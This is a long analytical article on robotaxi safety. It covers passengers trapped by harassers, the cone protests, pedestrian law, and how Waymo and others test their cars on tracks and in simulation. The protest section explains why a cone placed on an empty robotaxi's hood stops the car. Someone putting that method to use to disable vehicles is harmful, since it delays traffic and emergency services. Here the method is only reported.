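In September 2024, a woman named Amina was riding in a Waymo in San Francisco when a man stepped in front of it at a red light. The car stayed where it was and displayed a message promising help, according to 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic*. The man gestured for her to call him and tipped his fedora. He and a second man blocked the car for a few minutes.

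Even after they left, the car didn't move until Amina pressed the support button and reached staff who already seemed to know about the problem. The staff asked whether she needed the police, which she didn't, and Waymo later gave her a free ride. She told The Washington Post, for *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted*, that she had felt "powerless", though she found the staff helpful and was willing to ride in a Waymo again.

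Doug Fulop had a more frightening experience in San Francisco in January 2026, when a man punched the windows of the Waymo carrying him and two other passengers and screamed at them for "giving money to a robot", according to SFist, which summarises a New York Times report. Waymo's support staff told them to stay in the car. Nobody could take the wheel, and the company didn't drive the car remotely. A crowd gathered, and some people reportedly cheered the man on. After about six minutes, the man moved far enough away for the car to leave, and the police arrived later. Fulop told the Times, "This can't be the policy to be trapped there," and stopped using Waymo at night.

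Late one night that May, two vandals attacked Sherman Watson's Waymo in the city's Marina district and shattered the windshield while he sat in the front passenger seat. The ordeal lasted about ten minutes. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car, and that he thought his life was in danger.

At least one passenger in this position felt safer without a driver. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology writer, was in a Waymo in Los Angeles when five people on e-bikes surrounded it, banged on the windows and tried to open the doors. The car's cameras were recording everything, and he thought a taxi driver might have panicked and tried to make him hand over his wallet or phone.

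Drivers can also make passengers feel unsafe. A restaurant server named Madelline told The Washington Post that Uber and Lyft drivers sometimes made her uncomfortable and that she preferred to be alone in a car. Stephanie, a tech worker, had also felt safer without a driver, until a car full of young men followed her Waymo one night, honking and shouting. She now thinks she might want someone else in the car after dark.

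Waymo describes such incidents as extremely rare, and the chance of one on any single trip is probably very small. But by September 2025 the company was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). If people harassed or trapped passengers on one trip in 100,000, California alone would have more than ten cases a month.

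### The cone protests

In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel used a video to show people how to stop a robotaxi without standing in front of it. The group told viewers to find a traffic cone, make sure the car was empty and gently place the cone on the hood. It called the campaign the "Week of Cone" (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The campaign took place shortly before a planned state vote on letting Waymo and Cruise run robotaxis around the clock.

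Putting a cone on the hood probably works because the sensors keep detecting an object just in front of the windshield. The car can't steer around the cone or creep past it, since the cone moves with the car. One protester can therefore stop several cars, spending a few seconds on each.

Cruise told Taylor that the cones had little effect on its fleet, but that obstructing its cars could cause congestion. The protesters complained that the cars already caused congestion, blocked buses and emergency vehicles, and put the city under surveillance. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, gave them some support. Her department had logged 66 incidents since May 2022, and robotaxis had driven over fire hoses and blocked fire engines. State regulators still approved the expansion in August.

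By choosing empty cars, the protesters spared passengers what Amina and Fulop went through, but they still held up the traffic behind, which could include the ambulances they were worried about.

Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, argues that researchers should treat resistance as a possible response to legitimate concerns, not just an obstacle to overcome. Nordhoff analysed 325 comments that San Francisco residents sent to the state regulator. The residents complained of sudden stops, blocked emergency vehicles, poor access for disabled people and a lack of public consent to the testing.

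The comments are good evidence of what opponents disliked, but people who write to a regulator aren't a representative sample. The study's counts are also unreliable. A sentence counted towards a theme only if it contained at least two of the theme's keywords, and none counted towards illegal driving, even though the paper quotes several residents complaining about it.

### What else the car could do

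A car that responded differently to attackers would first have to recognise them. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who stand close in front of a stopped robotaxi mean to trap or attack it. Imagine software that detects 95 percent of them and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. The chance that a person it flags is really an attacker would be:

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9 percent

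About ten of every eleven people the software flagged as attackers would be harmless, and some of them would be confused or hurt. These numbers are illustrative, but attackers are certainly a small minority of the people who stand in front of cars. Any automatic response therefore has to be acceptable even when the software is wrong.

Sounding the horn mostly passes this test. It can attract witnesses, and a passenger in Watson's position should at least be able to do it. But it may enrage an attacker or startle a confused person into the next lane. Someone lying injured in front of the car can't respond to it, so the car has to stay still however long the horn sounds.

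Reversing moves the car away from the person, which is harmless if they are just confused. But a car at a red light often can't reverse because another vehicle is behind it. Even on a clear road, a car reversing at 5 mph pulls away from someone walking after it by only about 0.6 metres per second, and a runner will catch it. Reversing is also dangerous if anyone is behind the car or underneath it.

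Some passengers want the car to drive forward. Elliot, a Waymo rider in San Francisco, told The Washington Post he wished someone could have "slammed on the gas" when a man knocked on his window at a red light and flashed what looked like a knife. Even edging forward slowly could injure someone who has fallen or whose wheelchair is stuck, though most people would step aside. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked in a 2018 consultation whether a car should ever edge through pedestrians if those who didn't move risked injury. A human driver who fears for his life may decide to take that risk and can answer for it in court, but a car should not take it, because it will usually be wrong about who is attacking it.

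The car could instead leave sooner once the person steps aside. Suppose an attacker is level with the front bumper and walks at 1.6 metres per second. A car 4.7 metres long, accelerating from a standstill at 1.5 metres per second squared, takes 2.5 seconds to travel its own length, so he has to be 4 metres to the side for the car to get past before he reaches it. At twice the acceleration, 2.8 metres is enough. This might have shortened Fulop's six minutes, and the car could still brake if a confused person wandered back towards it.

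Self-driving cars could avoid some confrontations by turning away earlier. Madelline's Waymo came up behind two drivers who had blocked an intersection and were throwing things at each other. It waited for the road to clear, although a human driver might have turned off. If the software mistakes a confused person for a threat, a detour delays the passenger by only a minute or two. But that person may be hurt and need someone to stop, so the car should alert an agent as it leaves. Software trained to avoid trouble might also learn to avoid homeless people or whole neighbourhoods. And turning away doesn't help a car that is already stuck at a red light.

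Remote help is better suited to the problem, because a person looking through the cameras can often tell an injured man from an angry one. An agent could also ask him through a loudspeaker if he needs help. But agents can misread a scene, as one did with the school bus in Austin, and passengers received limited help. Fulop's agent could only tell him to stay put. After Amina's harassers had gone, nobody got the car moving until she contacted support. An agent who is already watching should be able to clear the car to leave as soon as its path is empty, while the driving system keeps checking for people.

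Calling the police is reasonable in any serious case, but they may arrive too late. When Stephanie called 911, the dispatcher told her they couldn't send a police car to a moving vehicle. The caller should describe what the person is doing without assuming they are attacking anyone, because someone who is confused may need an ambulance and could be in danger if officers arrive expecting violence.

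Video would help the police, but Waymo refused to give Stephanie and Watson footage from their rides. According to Barmann, police can't seek a warrant for Watson's footage unless Waymo wants to press charges. That leaves the decision to Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, although the passenger was the one in danger.

Giving the passenger full control would solve the problem only if the passenger were sober, calm and able to drive. A terrified passenger could run over a bystander, and a prankster inside the car could do so for fun. Waymo passengers can already tell the car to pull over or change its destination, but neither helps much when someone is standing in front of the car. The Washington Post quotes Philip Koopman as saying that passengers can't order the car to break the rules of the road, for example by driving at someone in self-defence.

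More limited controls would be safer. A passenger could have buttons to sound the horn, ask the car to reverse or send it to the nearest police station, while the planner still protected anyone nearby as usual. If the passenger mistook a confused man for a threat, the worst likely result would be a loud noise and a detour.

None of these measures would free a car whose attackers surround it and refuse to move. The car can only threaten them or wait until someone else makes them leave. This is a problem for the police and the courts as much as for engineers, and it revives an older argument about how much people outside the car should have to change their behavior.

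### The pogo stick dispute

In 2018, a reporter for The Verge asked Andrew Ng whether self-driving cars could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick if they had never encountered one. Ng is a machine learning researcher whose venture fund had invested in the self-driving company Drive.ai. He thought many companies' cars could handle it in a crosswalk, but that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be dangerous. He said companies should work with the government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate" instead of building AI to solve "the pogo stick problem".

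Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT, was so appalled by the suggestion that people should adapt to self-driving cars that he attributed it to a made-up "Professor Confused" in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*. He argues that the industry promised cars that would fit into existing streets and eliminate traffic deaths, and that requiring everyone to change their behaviour first would break that promise. If asking people to behave well were enough, he adds, governments could prevent deaths immediately by asking people not to drive drunk, but people still do that even though it is already illegal.

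Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who also studies AI, told the Los Angeles Times that Ng was "just redefining the goal posts to make the job easier". He added that if self-driving cars were safe only when kept apart from people, they would offer nothing that trains didn't already.

Ng's case is better than this suggests. He was asking people to avoid acts that would be dangerous in front of any vehicle, and no software can stop a car in less distance than its brakes allow. He also argued that people have always adapted to new forms of transport. They learned not to stand in front of trains, and drivers learned to be careful around school buses because children may run out.

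But the railway comparison is weak. A train can't steer and needs a very long distance to stop, so the people near it have to do most of the avoiding. They can avoid it because the tracks show where it will go. A robotaxi may turn up on almost any city street, and at 20 mph it can stop within about 15 metres. The school bus example supports the other side, since the drivers, who could kill someone, adapt to the children.

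Brooks uses trains to make the opposite point, writing that driverless systems have elaborate safeguards, such as glass walls on platforms, so that people can never get onto the tracks. A reader replied that London's Docklands Light Railway runs self-driving trains from open platforms. Brooks answered that a staff member on each train controls the doors. That is true, but controlling the doors doesn't keep anyone off the tracks. His broader point still holds, because a city can't fence off most of its streets the way a railway can fence off most of its route.

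American law has changed to suit a new vehicle before. Peter Norton, a historian at the University of Virginia, told the Los Angeles Times that jaywalking became a crime in most of the United States only because car manufacturers lobbied hard for it in the early 1920s. They wanted, among other things, to head off strict speed limits. This history shows that Ng's proposal could work politically, but it is a poor argument for the proposal's fairness, because pedestrians lost freedom over a danger they had not created.

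Public education has a better reputation. Maya Pindeus, who ran a start-up that models pedestrian behaviour, pointed to campaigns that Germany and Austria began in the 1960s. German pedestrian deaths fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016. But cars, roads and emergency medicine also improved a lot in that time, so the figures can't show how much the campaigns contributed.

Brad Templeton, who has worked on pedestrian signalling for Google, takes a middle position in *The dance between pedestrians and robocars* on Brad Ideas. He thinks robotaxis have an absolute duty not to put pedestrians at more risk than human drivers do, and should try to do better. Pedestrians can avoid darting out from places where no car could detect them. To deal with people who repeatedly force cars to stop, he suggests letting passengers submit the car's video to an enforcement office, which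 might use facial recognition to find repeat offenders. This would probably deter some people, but it would also let companies help police the streets with their cameras, which is close to what the cone protesters feared.

Ng's view of ordinary pedestrians has mostly not held up since 2018. Waymo has driven more than 271 million miles without a human driver, in cities where nobody first had to teach the public to behave. The company told the Los Angeles Times in 2018 that it aimed to handle the world as it is. Ng's appeal to the law makes more sense for obstruction, because a man who traps passengers knows what he is doing and could stop. A person on a pogo stick means no harm and will soon move on, and a child or a confused old man can't reliably follow a rule.

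### Offences by people outside the car

Prosecutors have mostly charged people who damage robotaxis, not people who block them. In July 2024, a man pleaded not guilty in San Francisco to 17 counts of vandalism over slashed Waymo tyres, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *Man Charged With Slashing Tires on 17 Waymo Self-Driving Cars* (2024). The cars' cameras recorded every incident, and the court held him without bail.

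A 45-year-old man faced four vandalism counts in August 2025. Prosecutors alleged that he dived onto the hood of one Waymo and put a cone on its sensors, and later caved in the windshield of another while a passenger was inside (Silicon Valley Daily, *Man Charged With Vandalizing Waymo Vehicles*, 2025). In July 2026, Los Angeles police arrested a man on suspicion of vandalism after he climbed onto a Waymo at a busy intersection and tore parts off it (International Business Times, *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo*).

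Vandalism is an odd label for an attack on an occupied car, because the penalty depends largely on the cost of the repairs. San Francisco police classified the attack on Watson's car only as "malicious mischief". California has a law that fits obstruction better in section 647c of its penal code, which makes it a misdemeanour to wilfully and maliciously obstruct anyone's free movement on a street.

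Since Waymo began serving Denver in September 2026, a man has stopped his Toyota in front of its cars, surrounded them with traffic cones and thrown eggs at them, without causing lasting damage. Waymo counts at least 30 attacks and has spent about $2,000 on cleaning, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* quotes one passenger, Jeff Hunley, who was "more shocked than scared" and felt safe inside.

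Denver's prosecutors declined to charge the man who egged Waymo's robotaxis. Their spokesman said that "because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed". They have since begun collecting evidence of damage, but on 3 December it was still unclear whether they could charge him, according to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Their explanation does not address the obstruction, which wrongs the passenger trapped in the car even if the car is undamaged.

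Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates new offences specific to self-driving cars. Under one, a person who illegally endangers road users could face up to 14 years in prison if this makes a self-driving car commit a traffic infraction that kills or seriously injures someone. The offence doesn't extend to Scotland, and the published text lists it as not yet in force. It wouldn't cover someone who only keeps a car stationary, though England and Wales already have a general offence of wilfully obstructing a highway.

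Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle's mechanism has also covered self-driving equipment and software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. The offence would not cover standing in front of the car, though it would probably cover disabling a sensor.

Rules on crossing the road vary more. Since 2023, California police have been allowed to stop someone for jaywalking only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision. They could therefore rarely ticket someone for walking out well ahead of a robotaxi, but might be able to ticket someone who jumps out from behind a pole. Great Britain has no general offence of jaywalking. China's Road Traffic Safety Law, as amended in 2021, requires pedestrians to use a crossing where there is one, but sets fines of only 5 to 50 yuan.

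### The care expected of the car

A pedestrian who breaks the rules still has some legal protection. California requires people outside a crosswalk to yield to vehicles that are dangerously close, but drivers must still take due care not to hit them. China's 2021 law reduces the liability of the driver's side if the pedestrian was at fault, and removes it if the pedestrian collided with the vehicle deliberately. The rule on deliberate collisions could matter after a stunt, although someone who jumps out expecting the car to stop doesn't intend to be hit.

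Britain's general standard for self-driving cars comes from section 2 of the 2024 Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), which requires the government to aim for them to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In its June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government proposed setting the standard at exactly that level. It argued that such drivers are safer than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. A planned UN regulation uses almost the same wording as the British standard.

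Critics told the government that the "careful and competent driver" standard was too low for machines that never get tired. Companies replied that nobody had defined a higher standard that could be measured. The standard is also vague about what a car should do when someone blocks it. A careful and competent driver wouldn't run over a man who was punching the windows, but might well sound the horn or back away, or might have turned off a block earlier. A car that only waits is safe for the man outside, but it may protect its passengers less well than that driver would.

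California relies more on supervision. Under its 2026 rules, police can issue a notice to a company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no set penalty, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The state's motor vehicle department could previously only suspend or revoke a company's permit, but it can now also restrict the company's fleet size, hours or area of operation.

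Companies must also report each "vehicle immobilization" and how long it lasted, but the definition covers only a car that someone has to retrieve or drive away. Fulop's car left by itself after six minutes, so a similar attack today would not count as an immobilization. Regulators could also require a report whenever someone outside the car keeps it from moving with passengers inside.

Another law, signed on 30 September 2026, will require companies to send a local technician immediately when an incident immobilises a car or obstructs traffic. Most of it takes effect in July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). A technician could lift a cone off a hood or drive a damaged car away, but would probably arrive after a six-minute attack had ended.

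## Staged tests on tracks and in simulation

Developers stage odd events on closed tracks and in simulation to learn how their cars respond. A chance encounter, such as when a man jumped out at a Cybercab, happens once, at a speed and distance that nobody chose and often nobody measured. In a staged test, developers can repeat the event, change one thing at a time and measure the result.

If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car going 20 mph and the car stops in time, that shows only that it needed less than 20 metres to stop. On a track, engineers can move a dummy a metre closer on each run until the car fails to stop in time. If that happens at 13 metres with the old software and at 11 with the new, they know how much margin the car had and that the update added two metres.

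### Odd scenes on the test track

By March 2016, Google had staged hundreds of odd scenes on its private track. In one, someone jumped out of a portable toilet beside the road, according to the Waymo post that described the leapfroggers.

Waymo's best-known test site is Castle, a former air force base in Merced County, California, where Google began testing in 2014, according to IEEE Spectrum. It has suburban driveways, wide avenues, a roundabout and a railway crossing. In a post quoted by Inverse, Waymo mentions people jumping out of canvas bags and skateboarders lying on their boards. Reporters visiting the site saw employees pretend to move house with a truck and furniture, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Offers Peek at its Secluded Test Bed For Self-Driving Cars*. They also saw a car pull out of a driveway in front of a self-driving minivan traveling at 25 mph, and the minivan braked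 smoothly.

Castle offered 20,000 scenarios at the time. In *The Waymo Driver's training regimen*, Waymo later put the number at more than 40,000, not counting variations. Waymo's staff take ideas from national crash databases, what test drivers see on public roads, and colleagues' own driving. Waymo has never seen some of the scenarios on a public road.

Google also needed its cars to recognise children, whose shape a costume can hide. Korosec (2015) reports in *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* that, around Halloween in 2015, Google had children stand around parked cars at its headquarters so that the sensors could record them. The software was meant to drive more cautiously whenever it detected a child, in costume or not. Because the cars were parked, the exercise was safe, but it could help only with detection and couldn't show how a moving car would respond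 if a child in costume ran into the road.

Outsiders have had little chance to check how the cars perform at Castle. Consumer Reports joined a press tour on which Waymo banned photographs and confiscated reporters' phones before they got into the test cars. A demonstration that a company has chosen and rehearsed shows what its car can do under favorable conditions.

### One test from script to pass criterion

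Waymo has a formal programme for emergencies that someone else causes. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain how it works. A test of a person stepping out from behind a portable toilet would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers choose the scenario because it appears in human crash data or Waymo's own driving records, or because experts consider it plausible where the cars will operate.
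2. They write a script that fixes the car's speed, the person's starting point and the moment the person moves.
3. They stage the scene on the track and record what the sensors detect, including the noise in the data.
4. They turn the recording into a simulation, so that each new version of the software can drive through the same scene without anyone restaging it.
5. They put NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive human driver, in the same situation. It tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and they keep the best result.
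6. They combine the results for a group of related scenarios, such as those with the same type of conflict and the same kind of road user. The software passes if it does at least as well as NIEON across the group on collisions and the risk of serious injury.

Waymo doesn't require the software to beat the NIEON model in every variation, partly because NIEON has the unfair advantage of knowing how each direction will turn out before picking one, which a real driver can't know. A car can therefore pass despite hitting someone NIEON would have missed. If NIEON hits the pedestrian in 12 of 100 variations and the software in 9, the software passes even if NIEON avoids a collision in 3 of those 9, though engineers should still examine those three.

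The programme doesn't weight scenarios by how often they occur, so its results don't estimate the crash rate. It also covers only the emergency itself, and a company needs separate tests for what a car does after it stops. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman and the Waymo that killed the cat KitKat both caused the worst harm when they moved again after stopping.

### Dummies that run out from behind parked cars

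Independent laboratories run simpler tests, mostly on ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking. In one test by Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, a child-sized dummy comes out from behind two parked vehicles. The current rules are in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026).

The dummy moves at 5 km/h (3 mph). The car approaches at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 km/h, and the laboratory times the dummy so that, if the car didn't brake, it would hit the dummy a quarter, half or three quarters of the way across the car's front. That makes 18 combinations by day and another 18 at night. The dummy's speed must be within 0.2 km/h of the target and its path within 5 centimetres, which no human volunteer could manage.

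The score depends on how fast the car is going when it hits the dummy. These are the bands for a car that approaches at 60 km/h:

| Speed at impact | Share of the points |
|---|---|
| No contact | 100% |
| Up to 10 km/h | 75% |
| Over 10 and up to 20 km/h | 50% |
| Over 20 and up to 30 km/h | 25% |
| Over 30 km/h | None |

The manufacturer predicts the result for every combination, and the laboratory randomly chooses five to check by day and five at night. If only one of the three checks in the basic range matches the prediction, the manufacturer keeps a third of the points for that range when it has supported its predictions with simulations, and none when it hasn't.

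Euro NCAP also tests whether a car copes with small changes to the standard scenario. The laboratory may move the dummy 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower, start it a quarter closer to the point of impact, or turn its path by 20 degrees. With the faster dummy, the car only has to avoid a result in the worst band. The tests with the hidden child are together worth 2.5 points. Crash avoidance as a whole is worth 100, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*.

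These tests are good for comparing cars' emergency braking, but they are fairly easy compared with the real event. Euro NCAP calls the dummy a running child, yet real young children can run twice as fast. The car also has to hold its test speed until the system intervenes, so it gets no credit for slowing down earlier because of the parked vehicles. Each run ends as soon as the car stops, so the tests don't cover a pedestrian who gets up, changes their mind or jumps out again.

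Passing such tests is weak evidence that software can safely drive the whole time. The Next Web (2026) points out that Tesla's Model Y passed eight driver-assistance tests while NHTSA was investigating the company's Full Self-Driving software over failures to detect pedestrians, red lights and oncoming traffic. Full Self-Driving steers and brakes, but a human must supervise it in the cars Tesla sells.

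### Replaying and changing an encounter

Simulation is cheaper than a track and can't hurt anyone. Google (2016) said in its monthly report for January 2016 that it was simulating more than 3 million miles a day, while its cars drove themselves 10,000 to 15,000 miles a week on public streets.

The simplest method is to replay a recorded drive with new software. When Google changed the angle of its cars' left turns, it reran its entire driving history of more than 2 million miles to check that nothing else had got worse. It also replayed every time a safety driver had taken over, to predict what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened.

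In a simple replay, recorded pedestrians don't react to the new software's driving, so the further the car departs from the original drive, the less reliably the replay shows what people would have done. For example, a pedestrian might have waited at the kerb because the original car kept going. If the new software stops for her, the replay still shows her waiting, although she would probably have crossed.

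Engineers can also vary an encounter in simulation, which Waymo's *How simulation turns one flashing yellow light into thousands of hours* (2017) calls "fuzzing". They rebuild a real place in the simulator, then alter the speed, path and position of the road users and add new ones, such as joggers zigzagging across the street. Finally, they check the improved software on the track and on real roads. In another case, when one of Waymo's cars had trouble with a roundabout in Texas, the company first built a copy at a test facility and then a digital version, according to Nextgov's *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars* (2017).

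Some simulated scenes are entirely invented. In 2016 Google had a team that thought up difficult situations, and Korosec reported that one involved people "snailing", or dropping to their bellies and crawling across the road. Korosec concluded that the car would now be prepared for this, which is true of snailing as the team imagined it. But once engineers have adjusted the software to handle a scene, passing it again no longer tests how the car handles surprises.

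### Searching for a near miss

Trying every variation soon becomes impractical. With 30 possible starting times for the pedestrian, 10 walking speeds, 12 directions and 20 distances from the car, a single scene has 72,000 variations. Adding 10 car speeds makes it 720,000. A search program can instead use the results so far to choose which variation to try next.

Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control*, ran a search of this kind at a simulated zebra crossing. A car approached at 30 km/h (19 mph), and the program chose whether it was 6 seconds away, 18 seconds away or somewhere in between when the pedestrian appeared. The researchers used 100 simulated pedestrians who differed in how they perceived traffic, made decisions and moved. For each one, the program tried 15 random timings. It then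 estimated which untried timing was most likely to produce a close call, ran that one, updated the estimate and repeated this until it had done 60 runs.

The researchers measured closeness by the time between one party passing the point where their paths crossed and the other reaching it. Eight of the 100 pedestrians had at least one encounter with a gap under 1.5 seconds, which the researchers counted as unsafe. The same pedestrians crossed safely on other runs with the same timing because the model's decisions are partly random, so a single successful run would have been misleading.

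The researchers then adjusted how far from a pedestrian the car starts emergency braking. They adjusted it separately using the eight risky encounters, eight random ones, and a cruder "jaywalker" model in which pedestrians dash out, freeze in the road or run back. They then tested every version on the same 100 encounters with the human-like pedestrians.

| Braking adjusted using | Smallest gap | Average gap | Runs with abrupt braking | Average delay |
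|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.05 s | 2.48 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Risky human-like encounters | 1.80 s | 4.96 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random human-like encounters | 1.23 s | 5.32 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker | 1.62 s | 5.52 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Wang and colleagues conclude that exaggerated pedestrians make a car too cautious. The abrupt braking supports this conclusion, but the delay is only a quarter of a second. The comparison also favours the version adjusted on the eight risky encounters, because those encounters were among the 100 used for the final test. The car was also very basic and yielded to pedestrians only by emergency braking.

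More importantly, someone who wants to cross the road is unlikely to dash out, freeze and run back, but someone doing a stunt may. A company could use human-like pedestrians to make the ride comfortable in normal traffic and still check that the car doesn't hit the jaywalker.

A program that searches for collisions also needs limits on what the pedestrian may do. Otherwise, it could always cause a collision by placing someone a metre in front of a moving car, and engineers would learn nothing from that. Comparing each result with a reference driver model helps separate collisions that better driving could prevent from unavoidable ones.

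### Simulated people and generated worlds

The standard pedestrian in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, heads for its destination and makes only simple attempts to avoid whatever is close. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it walked into several collisions, and whether it crossed had no clear relation to how much time it had before the car arrived. The human-like model crossed first in about 10 percent of runs when the car was 6 seconds away and in nearly all of them at 18 seconds. When driving software does badly with the standard pedestrian, the cause may just be the pedestrian's unrealistic behavior.

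To make simulated close calls more realistic, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, trained models of a driver and a pedestrian on 336 real ones filmed at urban intersections. They then trained the two models together in the CARLA simulator, where each adapted to the other, and generated 198,157 new encounters. The simulated movements differed from the real ones by an average of 7 centimetres, and participants in a Turing test couldn't tell the two apart.

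This is a good result for ordinary emergencies. But the generated encounters outnumber the real ones by about 590 to 1, and they all take place at two locations. The people in the original recordings were trying to avoid the car. There is no reason to expect a model trained on those recordings to generate someone who runs alongside a robotaxi and jumps out again, however many encounters it produces.

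Another approach is to generate the whole scene, including what the sensors would detect. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a very large collection of videos. An engineer can describe a scene in words, rearrange the street, control other road users' behaviour or have the car take a different path from the one it actually took. The model produces matching camera images and lidar data. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

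NVIDIA, which develops similar simulators, says they can generate pedestrians who change their behaviour when a car comes close or stops. That would fix the main problem with replay, if the changes resemble what real people do.

Neither company's description includes figures on how well driving software handled the generated scenes, or on how closely generated pedestrians match real ones. The T. rex costume mainly tests appearance, since the person inside presumably walks much like anyone else. Its simulated lidar echoes are also partly a guess, because Genie 3 learned from ordinary video. Waymo could check them at Castle by having an employee wear the costume, though a similar check with an elephant would be harder to arrange.

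### Missing ideas and human volunteers

Even an ideal simulator can only run scenes that a person or a program has come up with. Google admitted in its post about the leapfroggers that the real world could defy its "wildest imaginations". A search program can find the worst moment for a pedestrian to step out, but if the engineers only let it vary her timing and speed, it can't produce a scene in which she leapfrogs over a friend.

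Real people are the best source of unexpected behaviour, and they adapt to the car in ways a dummy can't. But staged tests are useful because they can be repeated many times, and that repetition is dangerous for a volunteer unless the car is already so safe that the test is less necessary. If a car fails to stop once in 1,000 runs on average, and a stunt performer jumps out in front of it 1,000 times, there is a 63 percent chance that it hits the performer at least once.

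Researchers can protect volunteers by slowing the vehicle down, as Soni and Fox did, or by replacing it with a virtual one, but people who know they are safe may be bolder than they would be on a street. A sensible compromise is to use dummies for close calls, and people only when the car has plenty of room to stop or isn't moving. Researchers then can't observe how a frightened or reckless person behaves in the last second before a real collision, so developers depend on recordings of unstaged close calls.

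### Tests by members of the public

Some car owners run their own tests on public roads. In 2022, a Tesla enthusiast posted a video in which children as young as five ran across a street in front of a moving Tesla using Full Self-Driving, or stood in its way. He argued that they were perfectly safe because the car was going at walking pace and their father was at the wheel, according to CarAdvice's *Safety regulator condemns use of children in Tesla safety demonstration*. NHTSA disagreed and, in a statement quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2022), told consumers never to create their own test scenarios or use real people, "and especially children".

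The low speed made the test safer but also much easier. At 3 mph, a car that reacts in half a second stops in less than a metre, so the video couldn't show what would happen at 25 mph. The children also learned that it is fine to run in front of a car.

Using a mannequin is much safer, at least on a closed road, but amateur videos are rarely conclusive. After one showed a Tesla hitting a child-sized mannequin in 2022, people argued over whether Full Self-Driving was on. The Drive reported that further evidence showed it was. Tesla owners then filmed their own tests, with mixed results.

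Accounts of later demonstrations vary just as much. InsideEVs describes a Model Y that was going about 20 mph and braked to a full stop, but too late to avoid the mannequins. Jalopnik's *Tesla Running So-Called 'Full Self-Driving' Software Splatters 'Child' In School Bus Test* describes a Tesla that recognised the mannequin as a pedestrian and didn't slow down. The two articles may describe different runs, and failing to slow down would be far more serious than braking too late.

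Some viewers objected that no human could have stopped in time for the mannequins in the InsideEVs report. That depends on how far ahead the mannequins appeared. From 20 mph, a car needs about 5 metres to brake even if the driver reacts instantly, so no driver could stop for a mannequin that appeared 4 metres ahead, but an attentive one should be able to stop within 20 metres. A useful test would record that distance along with the car's speed and software version, set the pass criterion in advance, and publish every run, including those in which the car stopped.

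## What handling stunts shows about robustness

A system is robust if it keeps working well in conditions its designers did not prepare it for. The argument that stunt videos show self-driving cars to be robust is weaker than it looks at every step: that nobody had foreseen the stunts, that the cars dealt with them safely, and that the cars can therefore be expected to deal with other unforeseen events too. In 2025, Waymo's cars also repeatedly failed at the far more ordinary task of waiting for a stopped school bus.

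### How hard the events were

A woman chasing a duck with a broom was only partly new to the software in Google's self-driving car. The engineers had not foreseen the chase, but they had prepared the car for a person in the road, and what that person is doing there hardly matters for braking.

It is also unclear how often the cars failed, because Google chose which encounters to show. Suppose its cars had handled only half of the odd events they met, and the safety driver had stepped in for the rest. After a dozen events, Google would still have had about six good videos for a talk. Videos chosen this way show that a car can handle such an event, but they reveal almost nothing about how often it does.

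The conditions were also favourable, since the woman was moving slowly and in plain view. The car was able to stop, and stopping was almost certainly right. A much cruder machine that stopped for anything in its path and forecast nothing would have done just as well. A test in which stopping is always the right response therefore can't distinguish that machine from a car that can interpret the scene.

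### Braking without understanding

Stopping is a robust response because it suits so many situations, probably including many that nobody has thought of yet.

A car also needs to understand a scene well enough to forecast what will happen next. It needs this to slow down before a child appears, to judge when an event is over and to recognise that it is blocking an ambulance. Stopping is not always enough. The Cruise robotaxi had stopped before it moved again and dragged a woman, and the Waymos that delayed emergency crews during San Francisco's power cut were standing still.

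Most stunts barely test this understanding. The one in the Cybercab video tests it a little, because the car had to decide when to set off again with the man still beside it. It braked well each time he jumped, but it drove on while he ran alongside, which gave him a second chance to jump. Whether that was a mistake depends on how far away he was, which isn't clear from the video.

### What six encounters can prove

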